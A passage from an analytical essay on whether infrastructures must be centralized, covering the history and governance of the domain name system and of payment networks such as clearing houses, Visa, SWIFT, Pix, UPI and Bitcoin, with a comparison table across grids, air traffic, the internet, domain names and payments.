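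This became unworkable as the network grew. Each new computer added a line to the file and also needed its own copy, so the traffic grew with the square of the number of computers, as Mockapetris (1987) pointed out in *Domain names*. A hundred computers downloading a hundred lines each makes 10,000 lines, but a thousand computers downloading a thousand lines each makes a million. The file also changed more often as the network grew, which increased the traffic further.

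Delay was another problem. Universities and companies ran their own local networks, but had to wait for the NIC to process their changes before the rest of the internet could see them. In *Before the DNS*, Goodfellow recalls keeping an unofficial table as a teenager because the official one was so often out of date.

Paul Mockapetris designed DNS in 1983 to solve both problems through delegation, in which a central authority gives another party control of part of a system, and that party may delegate parts of its share to others. For example, the manager of .edu delegated isi.edu to a research institute in California, which could then create any number of names ending in isi.edu without asking anyone. *Development of the Domain Name System* (Mockapetris and Dunlap, 1988) reported that DNS already held over 20,000 computer names, compared with about 5,500 in HOSTS.TXT.

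Growth had made it harder to run naming from one place, but DNS still has a central list, called the root zone. It lists the top-level domains, such as .edu and .uk, and the servers responsible for them. The root zone had roughly 30 entries in 1988 and has more than 1,400 today, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of names under those domains.

### From the root to a website

Suppose someone wants to visit icann.org, and no computer along the way has looked it up recently.

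1. The visitor's computer asks a resolver, a machine that looks up names, usually run by an internet provider.
2. The resolver asks a root server, which replies with the addresses of the servers for .org.
3. A .org server replies with the addresses of the servers for icann.org.
4. One of those servers, under the site owner's control, replies with the website's own address, 192.0.43.7.

The resolver keeps each answer for a period set by the answer's source, so it can skip the root the next time a customer asks for a .org name. Most lookups therefore never reach a root server, and few people would notice a brief failure of all the root servers.

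The top of the system involves three jobs, which different parties do.

| Job | Who does it | How centralized it is |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the root zone contains | The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit; the company Verisign produces the file under contract | One organization decides |
| Running the root servers | Twelve organizations, including ICANN and Verisign, with over 1,500 machines worldwide in 2022 | Independent operators publish identical data |
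| Resolving names for users | Internet providers, employers, public services and some individuals | Anyone may run a resolver, though most people use whichever one their provider or software selects |

### The argument for a single root

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, explained in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that if DNS had several public roots, two people who clicked on the same link could end up at different sites. DNS can't settle such a conflict, because a resolver accepts the first matching answer it finds and can't detect that somebody else defines the name differently.

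The Board considered whether two authorities could share a domain. They could agree, for instance, that one assigns names with an odd number of characters and the other assigns the rest. But both would then follow a single set of rules, so there would still be a single name space.

Critics thought the Board had mistaken a design choice for a technical limit. One of them argued in *RE: Statements against*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, that separate roots could synchronize their data. Competing sellers of domain names already did this through shared registries, and the root changes much less often than those registries do.

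The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because synchronized roots would all publish the same list. The Board's argument shows that the public internet needs one list, or several that never conflict, but not that any particular organization must control it. The Board noted that whoever runs a resolver chooses which root servers to trust. Nearly all operators choose the same servers because the others do.

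A name also needs to be unique only among the people who use it. Thousands of homes can each have a device called printer.local without confusion, because nobody looks up that name from outside the house. The *SSAC Report on the Evolution of Internet Name Resolution* (2023), by ICANN's security advisers, describes this local system as ideal for small networks and unsuitable for the internet.

### Alternate roots

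People have run rival roots since the 1990s. In 1995 the US National Science Foundation let Network Solutions, the company that ran the .com registry, charge an annual fee for each domain name. Many people thought the company was exploiting a monopoly, and some set up their own root servers offering additional top-level domains.

A name in one of these domains worked only for people whose resolvers used the rival root that offered it, so it was worth little. One rival root already had a .biz domain when ICANN approved a different .biz in 2000. The same name could then lead to two different sites, as the Board had warned, but few people noticed because so few used the rival root.

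### Zooko's triangle

Wilcox-O'Hearn (2001), in *Names*, asked whether a naming system needs a central authority. He wanted a system that no authority controls, that attackers can't cause to return false answers, and whose names people can remember. He doubted that any system could have all three properties, though he stressed that he hadn't proved it and invited readers to show him he was wrong. People now call this conjecture Zooko's triangle, after his first name.

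Systems with two of the properties already existed. DNS names are easy to remember, and DNSSEC signatures can make them secure, but everyone has to trust one root. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, derives a site's name from a cryptographic key. Anyone can create a name, and a visitor's software can check that the site holds the matching key, but current Tor names are 56 characters long and look random. A system that lets anybody point any name anywhere has memorable names and no authority, but it isn't secure.

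Finch (2012) objected that the properties aren't independent. A central authority can take a name from its owner and give it to someone else, which is an attack on the name's security. If he is right, the security of DNS depends on how trustworthy the organizations that run it are.

Wilcox-O'Hearn suggested a partial solution in which each person's computer stores private nicknames for long keys, much as a phone stores names for numbers. The nicknames are convenient for their owner, but a business can't advertise one because other people's computers wouldn't recognize it.

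Blockchains offered a more complete solution. Namecoin, started in 2011, records names on one, and the first valid claim to a name wins. A claimant first publishes a scrambled version of the name, waits for at least 12 more blocks of entries, and then reveals the name. This stops others from seeing the name and claiming it first.

Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, in *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, accepted that such a system can have all three properties, provided that the people who control most of its computing power follow the rules. But they found that only 28 of about 120,000 registered Namecoin names had substantial content and did not belong to squatters, people who register names in the hope of selling them. Namecoin made names unique but had no good way to allocate them. Its main registration fee halved about every two months until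 it disappeared, so squatting became very cheap.

Namecoin still has a single list, but its users agree on it through a procedure instead of relying on an organization to maintain it. They have changed that procedure several times. The Ethereum Name Service, which sells names ending in .eth, is more conventionally centralized. According to *AuthSC* (2020), seven people jointly controlled its root at the time, and it had no process for reassigning a name after a trademark dispute.

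### Avoiding collisions

The Ethereum Name Service has claimed more than 1.6 million names, according to *Blockchain crisis looming for new gTLD next round* (Murphy, 2025). These names don't conflict with DNS because ICANN reserves ETH as a country code for Ethiopia, so .eth can't enter the root. Other blockchain domains lack this protection. ICANN's latest window for new top-level domains closed on 12 August 2026 with more than 1,600 primary applications, according to CircleID's *After the Close*.

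ICANN's security advisers had asked it to let evaluators consider collisions with widely used alternative systems. Murphy reported that a high-risk finding could add $100,000 to $150,000 to the standard application fee of $227,000. The Ethereum Name Service also wanted ICANN to take existing blockchain domains into account, but opposed giving their operators preferential treatment.

The evidence so far fits the prediction that naming needs a single agreed source. The alternatives are small compared with DNS, and the successful ones mostly use endings that the root doesn't contain. This could change if popular browsers looked up names in several systems. Browser makers would then have to decide which system took priority, and that would give them some of ICANN's current power.

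### Postel, ICANN and the American government

For years, much of the authority over the root belonged informally to Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who had maintained the internet's lists of names and numbers since the ARPANET. Network Solutions held the master copy of the root zone under a government agreement. On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of the other root servers and asked them to copy the zone from his machine instead. Eight of the twelve did. The data were the same, so users noticed nothing. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, demanded that Postel reverse the change. Postel did so within about a week and said the change had been a test.

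The episode showed that whoever controlled the master copy depended on the root server operators' willingness to use it, and that the American government could get its way with a phone call.

The government was already planning to hand the work to a private body, and ICANN was founded later that year. But ICANN worked under a contract with the Commerce Department, and every change to the root zone needed the department's approval. Other governments objected to one country having this power, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The next year the department offered to give up its role, as long as no government or intergovernmental organization took its place.

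ICANN's members and participants spent two years working out new safeguards. Groups representing registries, internet users, governments and others can now act together to reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. The root remained as centralized as before, but ICANN now answered to many groups instead of one government.

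### Ukraine's request

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su and to shut down the root servers in Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), the three domains contained more than 5.8 million names.

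ICANN refused. Its president, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and acted to keep the internet's workings from becoming politicized, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. ICANN also said that independent operators ran the root server system. This was true of the system as a whole, but the Congressional Research Service found that ICANN managed the four machines in question. It could have switched them off, but their users' queries would have gone to other root servers, perhaps more slowly.

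Revoking the domains would have been far more serious. ICANN had never revoked a country's domain, and if it had removed the records from the root, sites under those domains would gradually have become unreachable by name from most of the world. ICANN therefore had a real chokepoint, and not using it was also in its own interest. Russia had already passed a law providing for a national domain name system, and other countries might have prepared to leave the common root if ICANN had shown that it would take sides.

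Days later, two large American carriers stopped serving Russia. Their decisions mattered less because Russian networks could still buy connections from other carriers.

Governments more often act below the root. American authorities have seized .com names by serving court orders on Verisign, which runs the .com registry from Virginia. Such an order removes one site, rather than the millions that a change to the root can affect.

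### Objections to ICANN and Verisign

Since 2012, Russia has pressed for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to take over DNS governance, arguing that governments should make these decisions together. Russia's candidate to lead the agency lost to an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, in 2022, but Russian criticism has continued. *Who Runs the Internet?* (Markovski, 2024) is ICANN's response to a Russian article that accused ICANN of managing the internet's infrastructure. ICANN remains subject to American courts and sanctions law, so the 2016 transition didn't completely answer Russia's objection.

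Other critics don't want governments to have more control either. Nottingham notes that some reject ICANN's oversight as illegitimate and would prefer distributed protocols to human governance. Such protocols still seem to need governance, since Namecoin has squatters and the Ethereum Name Service has seven keyholders. ICANN also has some reason to be lenient with the registries and sellers of names it oversees, because they provide most of its income.

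A more practical objection concerns the .com registry. Verisign, which bought Network Solutions in 2000, charges sellers a wholesale price for every .com name, and ICANN must renew Verisign's contract unless the company commits a serious breach. A new business can choose another ending, but an established one would have to change its web and email addresses to leave Verisign. Under an agreement with the Commerce Department, Verisign may raise the price by up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period. It raised the price four times between 2021 and 2024, from $7.85 to $10.26.

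The need for unique names explains why each top-level domain has only one registry at a time, but not why the same company should keep the contract indefinitely. The operator can change without affecting anyone's name. In 2003 .org moved from Verisign to a nonprofit, and its websites kept their addresses. When ICANN put the .net contract out to tender in 2005, Verisign won it again, but at a lower price. Verisign's defenders point to its long record of reliability and to competition from hundreds of other domains.

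The Commerce Department raised concerns about .com prices in 2024, and some members of Congress called for an antitrust investigation. The department and ICANN still renewed their agreements with Verisign that year, extending them until 2030. A new period in which Verisign can raise prices began in October 2026, and four more increases of 7% would bring the wholesale price to about $13.45.

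## Who coordinates payments?

Unlike the domain name system, which has one list at its top, the payment system has no single list of who owns what money. Each bank keeps its own accounts. When one customer pays another at the same bank, the bank lowers the payer's balance and raises the payee's. When the payee uses a different bank, the two banks also have to settle with each other. Clearing means exchanging payment details and working out what each bank owes. Settlement means paying those debts in cash, gold or balances at a central bank.

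### Why banks built clearing houses

In the early 1850s, New York's banks sent porters to one another to collect on bundles of checks. Thirty-eight of them organized a clearing house in 1853, as Osborne recounts in *New York Clearing House Association founded in New York City*. Their clerks met there in one room to swap checks, and each bank then paid or received a single sum instead of settling separately with the others, which among 38 banks would have meant 703 pairs. On the first day they exchanged about $22.6 million of checks and settled them with about $1.3 million.

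The saving comes from netting, or offsetting debts against each other. Suppose bank A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80.

| Bank | Owes | Expects | Result after netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | Pays 20 |
| B | 90 | 100 | Receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | Receives 10 |

The debts add up to 270, but only A has to pay. It pays 20 to the clearing house, which passes 10 each to B and C. Without netting, A would need 100 on hand to start the chain of payments, even though 80 would soon come back to it.

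If A fails before it pays, the clearing house can remove A's payments and recalculate what the other banks owe. B then loses the 100 it expected from A but still owes C 90, so instead of receiving 10 it must pay 90. If B can't, C goes unpaid too. The clearing house can prevent this by covering the missing 20, but then every member shares the cost of A's failure. Members who share losses want to inspect each other's books, demand collateral and keep weak banks out. A clearing house that guarantees settlement therefore tends to take on enforcement as well.

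### From the New York Clearing House to the Federal Reserve

During banking panics, the New York Clearing House also did part of a central bank's job. A member short of cash could pledge securities and receive loan certificates, which the other members accepted in settlement. But the Clearing House was a private association of banks, and it chose whom to help.

Accounts of the New York Clearing House's conduct in the panic of 1907 differ. Its successor, The Clearing House, says it lent to banks, the stock exchange and the city until the panic subsided. *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* (Humpage, 2023) describes its response as slow, discriminatory and insufficient, and considers the severity of the panic the immediate cause of the Federal Reserve's creation. Both accounts can be right, since a club can lend generously to some banks and refuse others. Clearing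 had also become a chokepoint. According to the Federal Reserve's *Purposes & Functions*, many banks and clearing houses refused to clear checks drawn on certain other banks, and some solvent banks failed as a result.

Checks between distant towns were a separate problem. Many banks charged a fee to pay a check that came by mail, so other banks sent checks through partners to avoid it. Federal Reserve History's *Check Payments* (2023) repeats the story of a check that went from Rochester, New York, to Birmingham, Alabama, by way of New York City, Jacksonville, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Cincinnati. Such detours were unusual, but collecting a New York check from another major city took 5.3 days on average in 1912.

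By 1918, four years after the Federal Reserve opened, the average was 2.4 days. Historians attribute this more to the Fed's new wire system, which let banks settle immediately instead of by mail, than to shorter routes.

The Federal Reserve never got exclusive control of clearing. Private banks kept processing most checks between cities, as the Minneapolis Fed notes, and some banks kept charging their fees for decades. In 1980 Congress made the Federal Reserve charge for its services so that private firms could compete with it, and it lost some market share. In the 1990s a commission considered whether the Federal Reserve should leave the business. Federal Reserve History reports that the commission advised it to stay, partly because leaving might have reduced competition and hurt small banks.

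Settlement is more centralized. Banks hold balances at the Federal Reserve and accept them as final payment, because the issuer of dollars can't run out of them. The Clearing House runs payment systems that compete with the Federal Reserve's, but its systems ultimately depend on those same balances.

### One card payment

Suppose a customer buys a $100 coat with a Visa card. One bank serves the shop, another issued the card, and Visa connects the two.

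1. **Authorization.** The shop's terminal sends a request through the shop's bank to Visa, which forwards it to the customer's bank. That bank checks the credit limit and looks for signs of fraud, then replies within a second or two. No money has moved yet.
2. **Clearing.** Later, the shop's bank submits the final details of the day's sales. Visa passes them to the customers' banks and works out each bank's net position.
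3. **Settlement.** Banks that owe money pay their net amounts, and Visa's settlement system pays the rest, usually within a day or two.

The shop might receive $97.50. Of the other $2.50, perhaps $2 goes to the customer's bank as an interchange fee, and the shop's bank and Visa share the rest. Interchange helps pay for fraud losses and customers' rewards, and it gives banks a reason to issue cards.

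Visa handled 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025 and connects nearly 14,500 financial institutions, according to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Very few of those institutions have direct agreements with each other.

### How a bank cooperative became a public company

Visa began as BankAmericard, which Bank of America launched in California in 1958 and licensed to other banks from 1966. To approve a large purchase, a shop phoned its bank, which phoned the customer's bank. Paper slips piled up in back offices, and fraud grew. Bank of America was also poorly placed to settle disputes among its licensees, because it competed with them.

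Dee Hock, who ran the card program at a licensed bank in Seattle, persuaded Bank of America to give up control. In 1970 the banks formed a jointly owned company, which took the name Visa in 1976. Each bank still chose its own customers, interest rates and annual fees. Common rules covered what no bank could settle alone, such as the card's format, who bore a loss, and the interchange fee. From 1973 a central computer handled authorizations, which cut the wait from several minutes to less than a minute. Hock later coined the word "chaordic" for organizations like Visa that mix chaos and order.

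Shared ownership didn't keep the network open to rivals. Visa and Mastercard, a competitor also owned by banks, barred their members from issuing American Express or Discover cards until American courts struck down the rules in the early 2000s. In 2005 merchants sued both networks, arguing that the banks were using them to fix interchange fees. Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa in 2008, partly to weaken the charge that they were cartels of banks. But unlike a cooperative, whose owners are also its customers, a listed company has shareholders who want profits. In fiscal 2025 Visa made $20.1 billion on revenue of $40 billion. That 50% margin may partly reflect how little an extra transaction costs on a large network, but it also suggests that merchants and banks have few good alternatives.

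The merchants' case is still open after 21 years. Under the latest settlement, Visa and Mastercard would cut average credit interchange by 0.1 percentage points for five years and cap it at 1.25% on standard consumer cards. Merchants could also accept standard cards while refusing premium or commercial ones. Economists working for the plaintiffs estimate the savings at $38 billion through 2031, about a third of the $118.8 billion that a merchants' group says the fees cost in 2025.

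The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge's approval* (2026). On 16 November, he ended a hearing on final approval without ruling, according to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*. Walmart and more than a thousand others have objected, partly because merchants still couldn't refuse a particular bank's cards, so banks would have little reason to compete on fees. If the judge rejects the deal, the case could go to trial in 2027. If he approves it, analysts expect an appeal, according to Adams's *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (2026).

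The Justice Department sued Visa separately in September 2024 over debit cards. American law requires a debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks, so that merchants can choose the cheaper one. The government argues that Visa undermined this choice through contracts that penalize merchants and banks for sending payments elsewhere. Visa denies having a monopoly, but Koeltl's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let the case proceed. Payments Dive reports that the two sides have until 29 January 2027 to gather evidence and that a trial is likely in 2028. The lawyer Stephen Aschettino told Payments Dive that whoever wins the argument over how to define the market will win the case. Visa's share would be much smaller if the market included cash, credit cards and payment apps.

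### SWIFT and the power to exclude

Banks in different countries often have no central bank in common, so they hold accounts with one another and send instructions to move money between those accounts. Most use SWIFT, a cooperative that 239 banks founded in Belgium in 1973 to replace telex. It gives banks identifying codes and carries standard messages among more than 11,000 institutions, but it doesn't hold customers' money or settle payments.

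Control of the messages alone has been enough to exclude banks. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to. Many returned in 2016 under the agreement on Iran's nuclear program. In 2018 the United States restored its own sanctions, and SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the American policy. In March 2022 the EU had SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks, and later others. The EU initially exempted Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas.

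In the same month, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains. SWIFT also describes itself as neutral, but as a Belgian company it had to obey an EU regulation. SWIFT's users own it, which gives them some protection against high prices but none against the governments with power over it.

The effect of the exclusions is hard to measure. Iran's oil exports fell steeply in 2012, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year. An excluded bank can send instructions by other means if a foreign bank will deal with it, and asset freezes often matter more than exclusion. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after politicians first threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, and China opened a cross-border payment system in 2015. Neither reaches nearly as many banks as SWIFT, but each new exclusion gives other countries a reason to prepare an alternative.

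### Public switches and private apps

Brazil and India have separated the payment network from the apps that people use. Brazil's central bank wrote the rules for the Pix payment system, which opened in November 2020, and runs it. The Pix directory links a phone number, email address or tax number to a bank account. To pay someone, a customer enters one of these identifiers in any participating bank's app, and the money arrives within seconds. The central bank settles each payment individually between the two banks' accounts, so no debts build up between them. It required all large banks to join, which gave Pix a wide reach from the first day. Individuals generally pay nothing to use it. Brazilians made more than 63 billion Pix payments in 2024.

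Critics object that the central bank regulates companies that compete with its own product. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, it suspended WhatsApp's new payment service in Brazil, saying it needed to assess the risks to competition and privacy. It did not allow transfers through WhatsApp until March 2021. A central payment system also depends on the security of the companies that connect to it. In 2025 thieves bought the login of an employee at C&M Software, which links smaller institutions to Pix, and stole hundreds of millions of reais from the accounts those institutions use for settlement.

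India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which started in 2016, lets somebody with one company's app pay a shop that uses another's. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a nonprofit that banks own and the central bank oversees, runs the switch that routes these payments. The switch sends instructions to the payer's bank to deduct the money and to the payee's bank to add it. The banks settle their net positions several times a day.

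UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of the year, it accounted for 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026) reported. Most of the value went through the central bank's system for large transfers.

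UPI is an open network, but two apps handle most of its payments. *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (Business Standard, 2026) gives PhonePe 45.1% of UPI payments in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9%. Their combined share has fallen from 85.1% to 77% in two years. In 2020 NPCI announced that no app should exceed 30%, but it has postponed the deadline twice and will probably do so again this month. An app above the cap would have to stop signing up new users.

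PhonePe's founders argue that anyone can enter the market and that the apps are completely interchangeable. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is a good point, because a customer can install another app and keep the same bank account. PhonePe's large share is therefore concentration rather than centralization. Even so, a failure at PhonePe could interrupt nearly half of all UPI payments until its customers switched.

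Central control of UPI is clearest in its prices. Indian rules have kept the merchant fee at zero since 2020, which makes it hard for new apps to earn money. NPCI planned a fee of 0.4% on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees from 15 October 2026, then deferred it until after Diwali (The New Indian Express, *NPCI defers 0.4% MDR on UPI transactions above Rs 2,000*, 2026). On 4 December, Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections* (2026) reported that the fee would probably wait until after state elections due before March. UPI's prices seem to depend partly on what voters will tolerate, unlike Visa's, which reflect what its shareholders want.

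### Bitcoin

Bitcoin, which began operating in January 2009, was an attempt to do without a central ledger-keeper. Any digital payment system has to stop people from spending the same money twice, and banks do this by each controlling their own accounts. Bitcoin instead uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep. It settles which payment came first by computing work rather than by votes, because one person could pose as many voters, which is called a Sybil attack.

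Computers called miners each gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses. The first to solve it adds its block to the ledger and receives new coins and fees. The puzzle's difficulty adjusts so that this happens about every ten minutes. Other computers check the block and reject it if it breaks the rules. If there are two valid versions of the ledger, these computers follow the one that took more work to produce. A payment is therefore never completely final, but each further block makes it harder to reverse. People receiving large sums often wait for six blocks, which takes about an hour. Anyone who controlled most of the miners' computing power could reverse their own recent payments or block other people's, but couldn't spend coins without the owner's key.

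Mining has become concentrated because its rewards are irregular. The network adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so a miner with a millionth of the computing power would win once every 19 years on average. Miners therefore join pools, which share out the rewards in small, steady payments. In 2025 the pool Foundry USA found around 30% of blocks, and Foundry USA and AntPool together found nearly half. In April of that year, the developer known as 0xB10C estimated that six pools mined more than 95% of blocks. 0xB10C counted smaller pools as part of AntPool if they seemed to copy its choice of payments.

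Pool operators mostly don't own the machines, and miners can leave within minutes. Many left the pool GHash.io in 2014 when it approached half of the network's computing power. Excluding someone is also harder than on SWIFT. In 2023, F2Pool left out some payments involving addresses under American sanctions, but other pools included them. An effective ban would need pools with nearly all the mining power to cooperate, which is more plausible when six operators choose the contents of almost every block.

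Miners can't set the rules alone either. In 2017 most of them, along with many large Bitcoin companies, backed a plan to double the basic size of blocks. Many users and developers refused to run the new software, and the plan collapsed. The size limit they defended keeps the ledger small enough for ordinary computers to check, but it also restricts the number of payments. UPI handles about 570,000 payments a minute on average, more than Bitcoin's ledger recorded on a typical day in 2025. Additional networks can bundle many small payments into a few ledger entries, but they add complexity.

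Most people also reach Bitcoin through an exchange, a company that trades coins for ordinary money and often holds them for its customers. Two customers of the same exchange can trade without using the shared ledger, because the exchange changes only its own records, as a bank would. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had handled most of the world's Bitcoin trading, collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins. The protocol kept working, but it had no way to return the coins. Regulated funds have since attracted investors who don't want to look after their own keys. When the first American funds to hold Bitcoin directly opened in January 2024, eight of the eleven entrusted their coins to one exchange, Coinbase.

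## What do the five infrastructures show about inevitability?

No central party keeps Bitcoin's ledger, but a handful of mining pools choose the contents of nearly every block. The other infrastructures also combine centralized and decentralized functions. In the table below, a function is central if one party controls it, delegated if a central authority has handed parts of it to others, federated if independent operators provide it through compatible services, and open if anyone may take part without permission. Where countries differ, the grid and air traffic columns mainly describe the United States.

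| Function | Power grids | Air traffic | Internet | Domain names | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | Central: regulators approve binding standards | Central: the FAA makes the rules | Open: anyone may help write standards, and adoption is voluntary | Central: ICANN decides what enters the root | Central: each network writes its own rulebook |
| Naming and identity | Federated: each operator keeps track of its own plants | Delegated: ICAO gives countries blocks of addresses | Delegated: registries hand out address blocks | Delegated: one root, many registries | Delegated: banks number accounts under shared codes |
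| Discovery | Central: a market operator collects the offers | Central: controllers track the aircraft | Federated: networks pass routes to neighbours | Open: anyone may run a resolver | Central: each network has one directory or switch |
| Live operation | Federated: areas balance themselves | Central: FAA controllers separate aircraft | Federated: each network routes its own traffic | Delegated: domain owners answer queries about their names | Central: one switch routes a network's payments |
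| Settlement | Central: the market operator bills and pays | Central: taxes in the US, a single bill in Europe | Open: networks sign private contracts | Delegated: registries charge sellers and pay ICANN | Central: banks settle in central bank money |
| Enforcement | Central: regulators fine violators | Central: the FAA penalizes violators | Federated: each provider filters its own traffic | Delegated: registries carry out court orders | Central: networks and governments exclude members |

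Half of the 30 cells are central. Air traffic and payments have five central cells each, grids have four, domain names have one and the internet has none. Even the internet depends on unique addresses, and Nottingham warns that a government or company that took control of allocating them could abuse the entire network.

### Cells that are hard to classify

Generators, balancing authorities and market operators each help operate a grid from moment to moment, so one label can't describe the whole operation. "Federated" describes only the balancing authorities. It would also fit live air traffic control in Europe, which has many national providers.

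The payments column treats each network separately. Visa's rules bind everyone who uses Visa, but a shop can also take cash or another card. If Bitcoin alone represented payments, most of the column would become open, and the number of central cells would fall from 15 to about 10.

Some labels describe the formal rules better than the balance of power. Anyone may join the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, but Nottingham points out that the cost of taking part favours large companies. Every mail provider may filter as it likes, but the largest providers' filters matter far more than anyone else's.

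### How the predictions fared

The number of participants is a poor guide to centralization. The internet grew to billions of users without a central operator, and growth forced the ARPANET to break up its central list of computers. American air traffic control became a federal job when it had fifteen employees. Texas has one balancing authority, while the much larger Eastern grid has dozens. But a common protocol isn't always enough as a system grows, especially if capacity is scarce. As flights multiplied, the United States and Europe each put one body in charge of matching them to the available runways and airspace.

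The prediction about unique names holds for aircraft, network addresses and domain names. It fails for grids, which work without a single list because a generator can help correct a shortage without knowing who caused it. Bitcoin shows that a function can need one answer without one operator, since its users agree on a single ledger that no organization keeps.

Coupling was the weakest predictor of centralization. The theory predicted that live operation would be most centralized where faults spread fastest, but individual machines handle the first seconds of a power grid's response, and onboard equipment handles the last seconds before a potential collision between airliners. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft while they are still miles apart and there is time to talk. When responses must be extremely fast, the rules seem to become centralized while the action stays local.

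In *Aligning modes of organization with technology*, Künneke, Groenewegen and Ménard (2010) make the coupling argument more precise. They classify tasks by how much of the system they affect and how soon someone must act, from immediate balancing to redesign over decades. Air traffic control is urgent and affects the whole system, so they think it needs central supervision. Designing a new locomotive is slow and affects one component, so competing firms can do it. This approach improves on a general appeal to complexity because it allows tasks within the same system to be organized differently.

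But Künneke and colleagues also think that balancing a grid usually requires an operator who can give orders, even though they describe the job as a matter of microseconds, which is faster than any control room can respond. They describe such control as a feedback loop in which equipment measures a value, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. A governor on a single generator can do all of this.

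*Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* presents a theoretical model in which centralized systems coordinate faster, while decentralized ones cope better with communication errors. Governors avoid this trade-off because they don't exchange messages.

The fraud prediction fits email, where filtering favours large providers, and card payments, where the networks set common rules about who bears a loss. Bitcoin is a partial exception because any computer can check a payment against the ledger, so a small operator can reject a forged payment as reliably as a large one. But this check can't detect payments that a thief tricked the owner into sending. Fraud seems to centralize enforcement mainly when somebody has to judge who is honest.

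### Signals that participants can measure for themselves

Complexity can't explain why some functions are more centralized than others within the same system. A grid relies on local action to stop a fall in frequency but needs a central computer to find the cheapest dispatch. A better explanation may be that functions centralize when participants can't measure what they need to know.

Any generator can measure the grid's frequency, and a low reading means it should produce more. Any sender can detect a lost packet, which means it should slow down. Neither has to rely on anyone else's report. But frequency doesn't reveal that a particular power line is close to its limit, so someone has to collect that information before deciding which power stations should run. The crew of a 1930s airliner flying in cloud could not detect other aircraft. No measurement can reveal who is entitled to a domain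 name, so people have to agree on a list.

A signal is useful only if participants respond to it suitably. Before the Iberian blackout, every power plant could measure its own voltage, but under Spanish rules, many renewable plants didn't respond to it. The signal also has to be hard to fake. Route announcements between networks are easy to fake, as the diversion of YouTube's traffic to Pakistan showed. Where the parts of a system hardly affect one another, they don't need a shared signal. Paganini gives the example of a home thermostat, which can control the temperature of one house without information about any other.

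This explanation fits the table better than complexity does, but it is incomplete, because a shared signal makes local coordination possible without guaranteeing that anyone will adopt it. Collision-avoidance equipment gave airliners a signal they had lacked, and crews in a Dutch simulator kept their own aircraft apart in dense traffic. Controllers still kept the job of separating aircraft, partly because many aircraft lacked the necessary equipment.

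The cases that suggested the explanation can't independently test it, but radio gives it some outside support. Künneke and colleagues note that regulators prevent most interference by reserving frequencies for particular users. Wi-Fi devices share frequencies but check for other transmissions before sending, so they can work without a controller.

### Accidents, ownership and the order of building

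Disasters have sometimes led governments to take charge, as with American air traffic control and the Federal Reserve, which Congress created after the panic of 1907. But two huge blackouts led to common and later mandatory rules for the eastern grid, without a single control room. *Interpreting transnational infrastructure vulnerability* (van der Vleuten and Lagendijk, 2010) found that people also drew opposite lessons from the same European blackouts. EU policymakers thought the grids were fragile and needed more central governance, while the power industry thought they were reliable because operators had quickly contained and repaired the damage.

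Critics often blamed the European blackout of November 2006 on the grid's decentralized organization. *Transnational Infrastructure Vulnerability* (2010), a history of that blackout, found that the grid had been organized this way partly for reliability.

Ownership and law explain some differences that technology can't, such as why SWIFT cut off Russian banks in 2022 but ICANN left Russia's domains in place. Owners may also exaggerate how much a system needs them. Künneke and colleagues warn that some parties have an interest in calling a task technically critical because this preserves their monopoly.

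*Report of a Workshop on “History & Theory of Infrastructure”* (Edwards, Jackson and colleagues, 2007) describes a common sequence in how infrastructures develop. Builders first create local systems under central control, and others copy them elsewhere with variations. Gateways later connect the incompatible systems, as the rotary converter did for electrical systems that used alternating and direct current. Control then becomes partly or wholly distributed among the linked systems.

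Growth therefore often connects existing centres without replacing them. This fits the eastern American grid, where utilities built their own systems before connecting them. It may also help explain why Europe has about forty air traffic providers and the United States has one, although the aircraft are much the same. European states already had their own services to connect, while the US federal government took over air traffic control when there were only three control centres. National sovereignty is an equally plausible explanation, and the two are hard to separate.

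### Reversals and concentration

Reversals are the best evidence against the strong claim because they show that the same function can work with or without central control. DNS replaced a central list of computers with delegated naming. The American government shut down its internet backbone and left the traffic to competing carriers. Bank of America gave up control of its card network to the member banks. All three systems then grew much larger, whereas the strong claim implies that growth makes central control more necessary.

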